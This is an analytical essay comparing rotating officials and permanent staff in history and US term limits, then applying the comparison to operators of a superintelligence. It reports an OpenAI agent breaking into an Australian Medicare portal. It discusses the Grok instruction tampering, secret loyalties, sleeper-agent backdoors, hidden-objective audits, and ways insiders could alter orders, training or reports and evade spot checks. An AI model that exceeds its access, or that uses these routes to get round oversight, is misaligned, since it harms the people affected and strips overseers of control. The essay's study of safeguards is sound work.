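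Frontinus, whom an emperor later put in charge of Rome's water supply, shared Cato's worry. He wrote that an official in his position needed his own expert knowledge to avoid depending on his assistants. Frontinus was appointed rather than elected, so a superior can evidently fear his staff even without rotation.

The Athenians restricted the staff as well. They chose most of their officials by lot for a single year, and a law forbade anyone to serve twice as under-secretary to the same office. The evidence for the law is a speech that Lysias wrote for the prosecution of Nicomachus, a former under-secretary, in about 399 BC. The city had given Nicomachus four months to write up the laws of Solon, and he had taken six years. The speaker accuses him of adding and deleting laws for money, and complains that the Athenians limited under-secretaries while letting the same men control the most important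 business for years. The speech is hostile, and the verdict is unknown. But the Athenians evidently saw that rotating officials were vulnerable to experienced secretaries, and they still kept Nicomachus on for years when a job needed his skills.

### Venetian nobles and their secretaries

In Florence, the Priors, who headed the republic's government, changed every two months. The city's first chancellor, a member of the staff they were supposed to direct, had to explain the basic procedures of government to each new group and give them a notebook of the rules of their office.

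Venice's Council of Ten was a powerful committee of nobles responsible for state security, and from 1539 three *Inquisitors of State* investigated leaks of secrets on its behalf. Lonardi's *L'anima dei governi*, a study of Venetian politics and espionage in the seventeenth century, describes how quickly the Inquisitors changed. They nominally served for a year, but had to step down when they left the Ten or finished a term as one of the doge's counsellors. Eleven men held the post in 1602 and 1603, and only one served a full year. The Inquisitors complained that the turnover made it hard to keep track of earlier decisions and current operations.

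The secretaries of Venice's Council of Ten came from the "original citizens", a hereditary class below the nobility. Members of this class could not hold political office but had a right to posts in the bureaucracy. Until the early seventeenth century the Ten's four secretaries served for life. According to Lonardi, their command of public business and the law made them much more important than many of the nobles in the Great Council. Venice then began to rotate the secretaries too, to curb their power, and in 1628 it transferred their election from the Ten to the Senate.

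Lonardi treats the constitutional disputes of 1582 and 1628 mainly as struggles among nobles, in which other nobles resented the small, wealthy group that dominated the Ten. The secretaries' power was one grievance in 1628, but it did not cause either dispute by itself.

Rotating the secretaries had its own drawback. The Inquisitors had seven secretaries in about twenty years from the 1630s to the middle of the century, so neither the Inquisitors nor the secretary had much experience of the work. In 1638 the Ten ordered that the Inquisitors' secretary should keep the job for as long as he served the Ten. Long service returned with Francesco Verdizzotti, who worked for the Inquisitors for twelve years between 1651 and 1667. His successor, Angelo Nicolosi, usually served for four years and then took two years off, serving 24 of the 34 years between 1667 and 1701.

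Nicolosi kept the Inquisitors' papers and accounts and wrote and decoded their secret letters. In 1681 an official of the pope's ambassador reported that the Ten deferred greatly to him in their decisions. At a priest's trial for theft and other serious crimes, many members seemed unwilling to vote for death, and Nicolosi reportedly had instructions to find a deft way of putting the death sentence to the vote. The report is one outsider's letter, but it describes the kind of influence that critics of rotation would expect an experienced secretary to have.

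Many nobles kept up with their secretaries by returning to the same post. Of the 43 men who served as Inquisitors in the 1670s, only 18 held the post just once, and Andrea Erizzo was elected twelve times between 1671 and 1709. Re-election preserved experience, but it also concentrated the office in well-connected families, which rotation is supposed to prevent.

The nobles could also punish their staff. Antonini's *‘Prostrate before your most merciful feet’* describes the case of Giacomo Vendramin, a secretary accused in 1612 of revealing state secrets while working for the ambassador in Florence. The Ten imprisoned him and took away his salary and posts. In 1614 he begged for his livelihood back, and the Ten agreed within two weeks. By 1617 he was reorganising and indexing some of the Republic's most sensitive records. The Ten could ruin a secretary whenever it chose, but it may have found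 one with Vendramin's training hard to replace.

On this evidence, the Venetian secretaries had a lot of influence and some control over information, but they did not usurp the nobles' power. Nobody seems to have doubted that the Ten could dismiss a secretary and be obeyed.

### Outsiders and local clerks in Qing China

Under the Qing dynasty, the magistrate who governed a county was the lowest-ranking official the central government appointed directly. A *rule of avoidance* barred him from serving in his home province, where he might have favoured his relatives or built a following. Brown (2025) explains in *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up* that the rule did not apply to the lower local officials, who often stayed in office longer than he did. They knew the local dialect, the customs and who had power over whom. A newly arrived magistrate might know none of this, so the rule left him dependent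 on these officials and their connections.

Gu Yanwu, a scholar who lived through the founding of the Qing dynasty, quoted an older complaint that officials no longer had hereditary fiefs but their clerks did. Clerks passed their positions to their sons and younger brothers. Gu proposed nearly the opposite of rotation. He wanted magistrates to come from closer to the counties they governed, and he wanted those who proved themselves to keep their counties for life and recommend a son or brother to succeed them.

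Critics like Gu belonged to the educated elite, which looked down on clerks. For *Talons and Teeth*, the historian Bradly Reed studied the archives of Ba county, in Sichuan. He found that clerks and runners (the office's messengers and police) often broke the law but followed informal procedures that were highly structured and even rational, so a clerk who ignored the statutes was not necessarily doing as he pleased. Local government could not have functioned without these clerks and runners.

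The complaints were not all snobbery. Brown cites a 1903 report from another part of Sichuan about the *yin-yang officers*, diviners who held minor government posts and supervised the local fortune-tellers. Some were charging the fortune-tellers more than ten times the legal fee.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to rotation. The government also put one magistrate over a whole county and paid the yin-yang officers no salary, so they had to live on fees. A magistrate who stayed twenty years would have known his staff better, but he would still have needed them to deal with most of the population.

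### Term limits in American states

American state legislatures offer a better test, because some states limit how long legislators can serve and others don't. Voters and legislatures in 21 states adopted limits in the early 1990s, although courts or legislators later undid them in six. Niemi and Rulison (2011) review the limits and their effects in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures and Their Applicability*. The most common limit was eight years in each chamber, and others ranged from six to twelve. The new members were about as interested in political careers as the old ones and tended to move on to other offices, although supporters had hoped the limits would replace career politicians with ordinary citizens.

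The limits increased turnover, sometimes dramatically. After the 1998 election, 60 per cent of the members of Michigan's lower house were new. If the argument against rotation is right, power should have moved from legislators to the people around them who stayed longer, most obviously agency officials, the legislature's own staff and lobbyists.

### Governors and agencies

*The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) uses a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states. It finds that term limits increased the power of governors and agencies over legislation and weakened committee chairs and majority-party leaders. Niemi and Rulison report that other well-informed observers, such as journalists and lobbyists, gave similar answers.

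These perceptions may be biased. A legislator who has lost a fight with an agency may well overestimate its power, and people in states with term limits may be repeating the familiar claim that limits strengthen the executive. But several studies have also measured what legislatures did. Research cited in *Limiting More Than Terms* (Hardwick 2024) found that California's legislature conducted fewer audits of agencies and requested less information from them after term limits took effect. Hardwick also cites a 2022 study which found that a larger share of bills came from agencies in states where term limits or scarce resources constrained the legislature.

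The evidence from budgets is more disputed. Niemi and Rulison quote two researchers who found a "significant erosion of legislative independence" in budget records. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* mentions studies in California and elsewhere in which term-limited legislators made far fewer changes to governors' budgets than their predecessors had. *Testing the Limit* (Butcher, 2020) compared 17 states with and without limits and found no distinct difference in final spending or in governors' vetoes. Governors in states with limits were somewhat more likely to get the budgets they wanted, but formal budget rules mattered more. Butcher thinks legislatures had largely adapted by then. If so, some of the early loss of power may have been temporary.

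Governors also fit the argument poorly, because they rotate too. By 2011 nearly three-quarters of the states limited their governors' consecutive terms, usually to two. According to the Wilson Quarterly, before legislative term limits, legislative leaders had often held power for more than a decade, far longer than most governors. The limits removed these rivals. Governors also work full-time, have large staffs and probably arrive with more political experience than a new legislator. Part of the power that legislators lost therefore went to another elected official on a fixed term, who could use it to supervise the agencies.

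### What happens when legislators know less

Butcher also looked for the mechanism behind the agencies' gains in interviews with 101 legislators from Missouri, Nebraska, Ohio and Oklahoma, which all have term limits. More than three-quarters of those who answered said they relied on agency workers for information at least to some extent. One Missouri legislator complained that agencies withheld information and "because of term limits they wait us out".

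More experienced legislators relied on agencies less. By Butcher's estimates, reliance went from heavy to light only after six to eight years, when many members were about to reach their term limit. That makes the year and a half in the calculation look optimistic, although a legislator can rely on an agency for facts and still question it.

Experience made no clear difference to how much time legislators spent monitoring agencies. About 60 per cent said they spent little or none. Some had no time, and others thought it was the budget committee's job. Butcher suggests that monitoring wins few votes, so legislators neglect it with or without term limits. This weakens the case for longer terms, because legislators who have learned how to supervise an agency may still choose not to. Butcher did not interview anyone in a state without term limits, so the interviews can't show how much the limits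 changed.

Hardwick's results are harder to reconcile with the argument. In autumn 2016 she surveyed the heads of state agencies, and 110 gave complete answers. Agency heads in states with term limits asked legislators for information less often, as she expected, since newcomers have less to offer. They also reported that legislators asked them for help less often, though she had expected newcomers to ask more. On a scale from 0 for never to 3 for at least weekly, legislators' requests averaged 1.16 in states with limits and 1.60 elsewhere, and the difference remained after she allowed for the type of agency and other factors. General contact between agency heads and legislators was about the same in both groups of states.

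The sample was small, and only 31 of the agency heads who answered this question worked in states with limits. If the result is right, new legislators may not know whom to ask, may ask junior officials, or may wait for the agency to come to them, as several Oklahoma legislators told Butcher it did. This doesn't mean that the agencies lost power, because an agency head may have more freedom to act if nobody in the legislature knows enough to ask an awkward question.

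Legislators who expect to leave soon can also try to bind the agencies by writing more detailed laws. Hardwick cites a 2019 study by Vakilifathi as evidence that term-limited legislatures do this, but elsewhere in the same article cites it as finding the opposite, that agencies' discretion increased.

### Legislative staff and lobbyists

The legislature's own staff are the closest match to the permanent staff in the argument, but the evidence that they gained power is weaker. Niemi and Rulison report that legislatures with term limits tended to hire more experienced staff. In California, bills became broader and more complex under term limits, perhaps because new members left more of the drafting to experts. But members can rely on staff to draft a bill without letting them decide what it should do. The Wilson Quarterly, summarising an article by the journalist Alan Greenblatt, says there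 is little evidence that staff imposed their own views on inexperienced members. It adds that turnover was often as high among staff as among legislators, which would mean that many staff were not permanent.

Under term limits, new members needed lobbyists more for information about policy. But the limits also removed the veterans whom some lobbyists had spent years befriending, and the newcomers were more suspicious. Lobbyists had to introduce themselves and make their case again every few years. One former legislator turned lobbyist told Greenblatt that he often skipped the legislature and went straight to agency officials, who could "outwait and outlast anyone".

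North Dakota's voters approved term limits in 2022, and the legislature commissioned a study of the likely effects. *Impact of Term Limits Study Report* (Garty, Oban and Mitchell, 2026) lists a shift of influence towards staff and outside groups as one of five main effects. It draws on interviews, focus groups and surveys, including one that 86 of the 141 legislators answered. The limits will not force anyone out until 2028, so these effects are forecasts. The consultants also used research from other states to write their questions, so the answers do not independently confirm that research.

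### Breaking up alliances

The lobbyists' experience suggests a benefit of rotation that the simple calculation leaves out. A long-serving office-holder learns the staff's tricks, but he may also befriend the staff or share in their profits. China's rule of avoidance and American term limits were both meant to prevent such relationships.

The calculation can include them. Suppose again that learning takes a year and a half, but that after three years the office-holder becomes an ally of the staff and stops checking them.

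| Length of term | Learning | Independent supervision | Allied with the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 years | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 years | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 8 years | 19% | 19% | 62.5% |

With these numbers, which are also invented, the best term is three years, and eight years is slightly worse than two. Lengthening terms helps up to three years, as critics of rotation argue, but does harm after that, as its supporters argue. The best length depends on how quickly office-holders learn the job compared with how quickly they form ties that could corrupt them, which probably varies a lot between jobs. Long terms would suit a treasury with complicated accounts and few opportunities for bribery. Shorter ones would be better in a licensing office, where the rules are simple and the applicants are rich.

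### Making short terms less costly

Governments can also keep short terms and reduce their drawbacks, for example by staggering them. Suppose the eight members of a council all take office on the same day for two-year terms, and each needs eighteen months to learn enough to check the staff. No member can check the staff until the last six months of the term, when all of them can. If one member is replaced every three months instead, two of the eight always have at least eighteen months' experience. The average share of members able to check the staff is 25 per cent under both arrangements, but the staggered council is never made up entirely of beginners. This helps only if the six less experienced members listen to the other two.

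Training has a larger effect in the calculation. Cutting the learning period from eighteen months to six raises the share of a two-year term left for supervision from 25 to 75 per cent, compared with a rise from 81 to 94 per cent for an eight-year term. Niemi and Rulison found that legislatures with term limits had expanded their training, but doubted that courses could fully replace years of experience.

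It also matters who teaches newcomers, because those who learn the job from the staff, as the Florentine Priors did, may learn to see it as the staff do. Some of North Dakota's legislative leaders suggested using former legislators as mentors. Cato got his training partly from people with experience of the quaestorship.

North Dakota also approved a plan to add 25 legislative staff in each of two successive two-year budget periods. Giving legislators their own experts makes sense if the danger is that agencies know more than they do, but it adds to any danger from the legislature's own staff. Oklahoma took a narrower approach in 2019, when it created an office to investigate spending and report to legislators. Such an office can check the agencies, but legislators then have to judge its work as well.

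Rotating the staff is the most direct answer, but Venice's experience shows why governments hesitate to do it. New staff have less power over their superiors, but neither they nor their superiors may know enough to act. Venice changed secretaries frequently for several decades and then went back to long service. Moving staff between offices might do less harm, because they would keep their general skills but lose their hold on a particular post. Verdizzotti and Nicolosi spent some years in other posts, but each returned to the Inquisitors.

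### Does rotation only strengthen the staff?

The evidence does not justify the word "only". American term limits removed some of lobbyists' old friends from the legislature, and much of the power that legislators lost went to governors, who usually faced term limits themselves. Legislative staff should have been among the main winners, but they do not clearly seem to have gained. In Venice, secretaries became influential while nobles rotated through the offices above them, but some of those nobles were experienced men who had been elected five or ten times.

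Good evidence supports the weaker claim that permanent officials tend to gain influence when office-holders rotate, especially if terms are short compared with the time it takes to learn the work and nobody helps the newcomers. Even then, a government may have good reasons to rotate its leaders. Venetian nobles feared that one of their own might become too powerful, and a secretary who could never hold political office threatened them less than a colleague who refused to leave it.

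## Who stands between commanders and an AI system

A government that commanded a superintelligence might well have rotating leaders and permanent staff too. Suppose a council of nine people gives orders to an obedient superintelligence. Members serve two-year terms, while the council's twelve operators stay for twenty years. If no member returns to the council, an operator will work for 90 members over a career. If operators also join and retire at a steady rate, they will have about 120 years of combined experience on an average day, compared with nine years for the council.

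The council has formal authority over the system throughout. Its real authority depends partly on what happens to an order after the vote.

### The path of an order

Suppose the council votes six to three that the system should protect the towns along a river from flooding, within a fixed budget and without forcing anyone to move. There are six jobs between this vote and the report that comes back to the council, and two operators do each one.

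One pair turns the decision into a precise task. They have to settle points the council never discussed, such as whether a hamlet of thirty houses is a town, whether the defences must hold against the worst flood in fifty years or two hundred, and whether buying out a reluctant farmer counts as forcing him to move. Because somebody has to fill these gaps, a drafter who fills them to suit himself leaves little trace. A council member who compared the task with the resolution might notice. Otherwise, the people of the hamlet may not find out until the next flood.

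The task then goes to the holders of the council's credentials, the digital keys by which the system recognises an order as the council's. They could delay the task or submit an order that the council never approved. An obedient system would carry out that order too, because a valid key, like a Ming seal, shows where an order came from but not who decided it. Anyone who compared the orders the system received with the minutes of the council's votes would catch a false order, unless the key-holders kept both records.

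The system reads every task together with its standing instructions, which another pair writes. These might specify how much risk to accept, what to leave out of reports and whom to ask when an order is unclear. One new line could change how the system handles thousands of later orders, although the orders themselves would look the same. A member who read the instructions could spot a crude change. But a line referring all unclear orders to the operators would look routine, and it would give them a say in every order they could call unclear.

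The operators who train the system did most of their work before the council voted. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers that determines how the system responds. A trainer could bias the system towards particular people or kinds of solution, and nobody can yet reliably find such a bias by inspecting the numbers. Finding it may take long experiments, which the other ten operators may be no better able to run than the council is.

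The system now produces a plan, perhaps 400 pages on embankments, pumps and spillways. Two checkers compare it with the task before any work begins. They could pass a plan that breaks the council's conditions, or keep sending back one they dislike. If they kept sending plans back, the council would see only that the project was late, and it might blame the system.

When the works are finished, the last pair condenses the record into two pages for the council. Suppose the system has kept the towns dry by letting the river flood farmland every few winters, and half the farmers have sold their land and left. The pair could accurately write that nobody was ordered to move. The council would learn about the flooding and the departures only if a farmer reached one of its members or a member read the full record, and a council that issues hundreds of orders a year will not read many full records.

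False orders are the easiest of these abuses to expose, because two documents will not match. Drafting and summarising are harder to police, because the council wants the people doing them to use judgement, and a biased judgement can look much like an honest one. The people in these posts might check one another, but after fifteen years in the same office a checker may be reluctant to embarrass a drafter.

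### The changes to Grok's instructions

Changes to an AI system's standing instructions have twice taken Elon Musk's company xAI by surprise. In one case, in February 2025, users found that the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, directed it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. Users could find it because xAI let them see the instructions.

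The second change came at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to the xAI statement that Gizmodo quotes. Grok then began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also called the February change unauthorised.

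xAI already required a review of such changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that someone had "circumvented" this process, and its promise of extra checks on employees. The company also posted Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It did not say what had happened to the people responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

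Users noticed the May change within hours because Grok raised South Africa in unrelated conversations. An instruction that made Grok slightly more favorable to one politician would have been much harder to notice. Publishing the instructions helps reveal such changes, if the published text is the one in use. Outsiders also have only xAI's word that nobody with the authority to approve either change did so.

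### Whose instructions count

AI companies publish rules about which instructions their models should follow when instructions conflict. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, then OpenAI's other instructions, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Guidelines that developers and users may override come last. Text that the model comes across, such as a web page, has no authority by default.

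Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then the business that deploys the model, then the user, though this order is not strict. A business may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. Claude should refuse to help even Anthropic gain power illegitimately, and should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

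These rules cover disagreements between a company and its customers much more fully than disagreements within the company. A model can detect that an instruction came through the company's channel, but it generally cannot determine whether the board approved it or one engineer added it alone. In the instructions Grok received, the unauthorised lines looked no different from the authorised ones.

The council could have its system rank the council's orders above everyone else's. But the system would then give the highest rank to anything the credential holders submitted in the council's name.

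### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Governments that do not run an AI system may depend on its owner to tell them what it has done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model working through a task by itself, broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November show that news of the breach travelled slowly.

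Someone at OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then got into the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.

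On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it four days later.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | At most 54 |
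| From that record to the email | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |

The total is 92 days. For much of the first stage, OpenAI's leaders may have known no more than the Australians did. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company began its review only after a separate incident in July. OpenAI then waited to tell the agencies because it wanted to finish investigating and give them a detailed account. It later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

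OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and the company conceded that it had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

OpenAI decided when to tell the government about the breach and how much to include in the first message. The documents do not show that it meant to keep the breach secret, and wanting to finish an investigation is an ordinary reason for delay. Services Australia could test its own portal once it knew where to look, but it was less able to check OpenAI's statement that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records, because much of the relevant evidence was in OpenAI's logs. The government also caused some of the delay, because the news then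 had to pass through several layers of Australian officials.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

An independent inspector can give outsiders another source of information, but can publish only what the company allows. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing research.

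METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's internal evidence, including training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to METR's list as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic was entitled to remove any non-public information before publication, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

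A committee of Britain's House of Commons asked for the full version. On 4 December Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused. White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work hard for others to verify, but called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) argued that the reasons against publishing the material did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

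Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, since details of how to speed up AI research could help its competitors move faster, and many people already think the field is moving too fast. But Byrne is right that the reason applies mainly to publishing the report. A confidential copy might leak, though the committee could lower that risk by reading the report at Anthropic's offices.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a fuller private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor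 of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic had let it see both.

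Neither the Australian government nor the Commons committee commanded these companies' systems, so nobody usurped their power. They were like a council that reads only the summary. A council would at least have the right to demand the full record, although someone would need to tell it that the record was worth reading.

### Singular and secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize a state, and identifies three dangers.

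*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems obey one leader or a small group. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaced them with obedient machines would no longer need their cooperation. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat hurries to buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but given no clear rule for when the two conflict. In some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders.

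A Roman emperor guarded by such machines would not have needed to pay donatives. He would have depended instead on whoever built them, which leads to the second danger.

*Secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than a system's declared commanders. The system would behave properly in tests and daily work but advance that person's interests when it could. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely source, ahead of government officials and foreign powers. If a chief executive had replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems, he could have them make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might end up in the army, and no other human would have to know. METR has found that AI is already doing much to speed up research at Anthropic, so one part of this scenario, AI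 systems building their successors, seems less remote than it did in 2025.

The third danger, *exclusive access*, requires no change to the system's loyalties. A few officials or executives might be the only people able to use the most capable systems, perhaps because they had barred everyone else on security grounds. They could then get better help with strategy, persuasion, weapons and cyberattacks than anyone else.

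Most of the plotters in the report are leaders such as heads of state, generals and chief executives. In the council example, they would be commanders trying to keep power beyond their terms. But an operator with the same access could do similar things. The twelve operators use the system every day, while council members may reach it only through them. If a trainer instilled a secret loyalty in the system, it could outlast ten councils. Dismissing the trainer might not remove that loyalty if the system had already helped to train its successor.

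A secretly loyal system would not be obedient in the sense assumed so far, but the council could not tell this from the system's ordinary behaviour. In practice, the council would have to verify that its system was obedient, and might need the trainers' help to do so.

The argument is a forecast about AI systems far more capable than those of 2025. Its scenarios of singular and secret loyalty also assume that governments and armies come to rely on such systems. The report recommends, among other things, that companies audit their models for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable ones with several independent groups. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards.

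Experiments give some idea of how hard the audits would be. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere reported training language models to behave well until a particular cue appeared. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Reacting to a fixed cue is much simpler than serving a person's interests in many different situations, so the result does not show that anyone could build a full secret loyalty into a model.

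In March 2025 Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, described an experiment in which they gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team failed without access to either. A council that could only exchange messages with its AI system would be in much the same position as the fourth team, and the operators would decide whether the council got more access.

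## Would operators take over from commanders? The argument premise by premise

If twelve operators control what the council learns about its own system, they might come to rule in its place. The argument that they would has five premises:

1. The commanders cannot instruct the system or check its work without the operators.
2. The operators can alter an order or a report without anyone noticing.
3. The operators have something to gain from this and can act together.
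4. The system carries out whatever arrives through the authorised channel.
5. The commanders cannot replace the operators without losing the use of the system.

Most of this resembles what made intermediaries dangerous at historical courts. The premise about gain fills a gap in that account, since Cardinal Mazarin had every opportunity to usurp Louis XIV's power and did not try. The premise about the authorised channel has no close historical equivalent. Even the Han Secretariat's staff hesitated over the edict that the eunuchs drafted in 189, whereas a perfectly obedient system would not hesitate.

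Operators could still have considerable power even if only some of the premises were true. If the council could easily replace them but the rest of the argument held, their position would be roughly like that of Liu Jin under the Ming, who decided a great deal until somebody denounced him.

### Talking to the system directly

A superintelligence would understand ordinary language, so a council member might not need operators. She could ask it how it had interpreted "town" in the flood order, or what had happened to the farmers. A Ming emperor could not question a memorial this way.

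But she would need to know whether she was talking to the system that runs the pumps or to a copy that the operators keep for visitors. It might have standing instructions to omit land sales from its answers. If the trainers had biased it, the bias would affect its answers to questions about bias. Somebody has to vouch that no one has altered the system, and the operators are best able to do so.

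Direct access therefore makes the council less dependent on its operators, who no longer have to explain floods or find old papers for it. But the council still needs someone to assure it that the system is sound. It could give that narrower job to an outsider, although an outsider would also struggle to find a well-hidden bias.

### Altering orders unnoticed

Computers can record every order, report and change of instructions. Council members may not have time to read these records, but the system could read a year of them in minutes and list every task that departed from the council's vote.

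Even spot checks would make frequent tampering risky for an operator. Suppose the council traces one order in ten from the vote to the result, and that this always exposes tampering. An operator would then have a 90 per cent chance of getting away with altering one order but only a 12 per cent chance with twenty, and ruling in the council's name might require altering hundreds.

This calculation overstates the council's safety. A slanted draft need not contradict the vote, and an operator who wants lasting control could make a single change to the standing instructions or the training that has the same effect as hundreds of altered orders. The second premise is therefore most plausible for the four operators who train the system or write its instructions, and least plausible for the two who hold the keys.

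### What operators would gain

Most people in trusted technical jobs never try to seize power, and an operator with a good salary has a lot to lose. But he could misuse his position without wanting to rule. He might do it for money from a builder who wants the embankment contract, or because a foreign government has recruited him.

Two cases from 2026 illustrate these temptations, though both are still allegations. In 2025 Albania's government made Diella, an AI avatar, a cabinet minister. The prime minister says it will eventually help to evaluate bids for government contracts. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Those tenders did not include Diella's own development. But if the accusations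 are true, these officials would have had an obvious reason to influence how Diella judged bids.

The other case concerns a suspected insider at OpenAI. On 13 October 2026 the Department of Justice announced charges against an employee for using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). The charges do not involve tampering with a model. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son left the country.

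Operators might also be rivals, as courtiers were. One of Liu Jin's fellow eunuchs brought him down, and an operator who exposed a colleague's plot could expect the council's gratitude. But twelve people who share an office can reach an agreement more easily than thousands of guardsmen. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson lists easy coordination, hidden actions and difficulty of replacement among the things that make agents harder to control.

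A small group has less of an advantage if it has to keep its secret for years. Suppose each plotter has a 5 per cent chance per year of giving the plot away, by mistake or on purpose.

| Plotters | Time they need | Chance the secret holds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 guardsmen | 1 day | 97% |
| 2 operators | 5 years | 60% |
| 12 operators | 1 year | 54% |
| 12 operators | 5 years | 5% |

The two hundred guardsmen who marched on Pertinax needed secrecy for a few hours at most, but operators who govern through altered orders need it for as long as they govern. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and people who have already committed a crime together may be less likely to talk. Still, a long plot is easier to keep secret with fewer people in it. The greatest danger may come from two trainers who plot without the other ten operators knowing.

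### Orders through the proper channel

The fourth premise seems to assume that a superintelligence would have surprisingly poor judgment. If it had followed the council's debates, it might find a properly signed order to double the operators' pay suspicious, and refuse it or raise the alarm. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers adopt rules against AI systems helping with coups, and that systems that do AI research refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty.

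To raise the alarm, the system would have to identify the right person to tell. It receives messages and keys, and the operators may control both. They could read a warning sent through them before it reached the commander, just as Liu Jin received a copy of every memorial, including any complaint about him, before the emperor saw it.

Turnover on the council makes the problem harder. Whenever a member leaves, someone must tell the system to recognise her successor instead of her. This will happen about eighty times in an operator's career. Operators who handled these changes could add a commander of their own. They could also tell the system that the members who were complaining had already left office, and it would then treat the real council as impostors.

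*AI Agents are not ready* describes a related confusion that arises even when no one is plotting. Trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape how an AI agent behaves, so it does not have the single principal that American agency law assumes. A council could make its own position clearer by letting the system attend its votes. An operator would then have to fake a meeting as well as a signature. That would be harder, but perhaps not much harder for an operator who controls the cameras.

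A system that questions properly signed orders is also no longer simply obedient. It has to judge what the council really wants, and it might judge wrongly.

### Dismissing all twelve

The operators have no estates or soldiers. The council could cancel their passes in an afternoon, and a superintelligence could presumably teach twelve newcomers the work or do most of it without them. The council would have replacements even more readily available than Weber's monarchs did.

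This solution relies on the system being sound. If the old operators had altered it, the system might teach their successors to leave the alteration alone. The operators could also refuse to hand over the keys, or threaten to quit together in the flood season, when the council could not risk a week without the system.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but a threat of mass resignation helped to reverse the decision. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels to the dangers of AI, recounts that more than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his team. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

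The case is only a partial precedent. Altman ran the company, and it needed its staff to build its next models. A council that already had a superintelligence would need its staff much less. Its operators might also have few other employers to go to, unless a rival government wanted what they knew.

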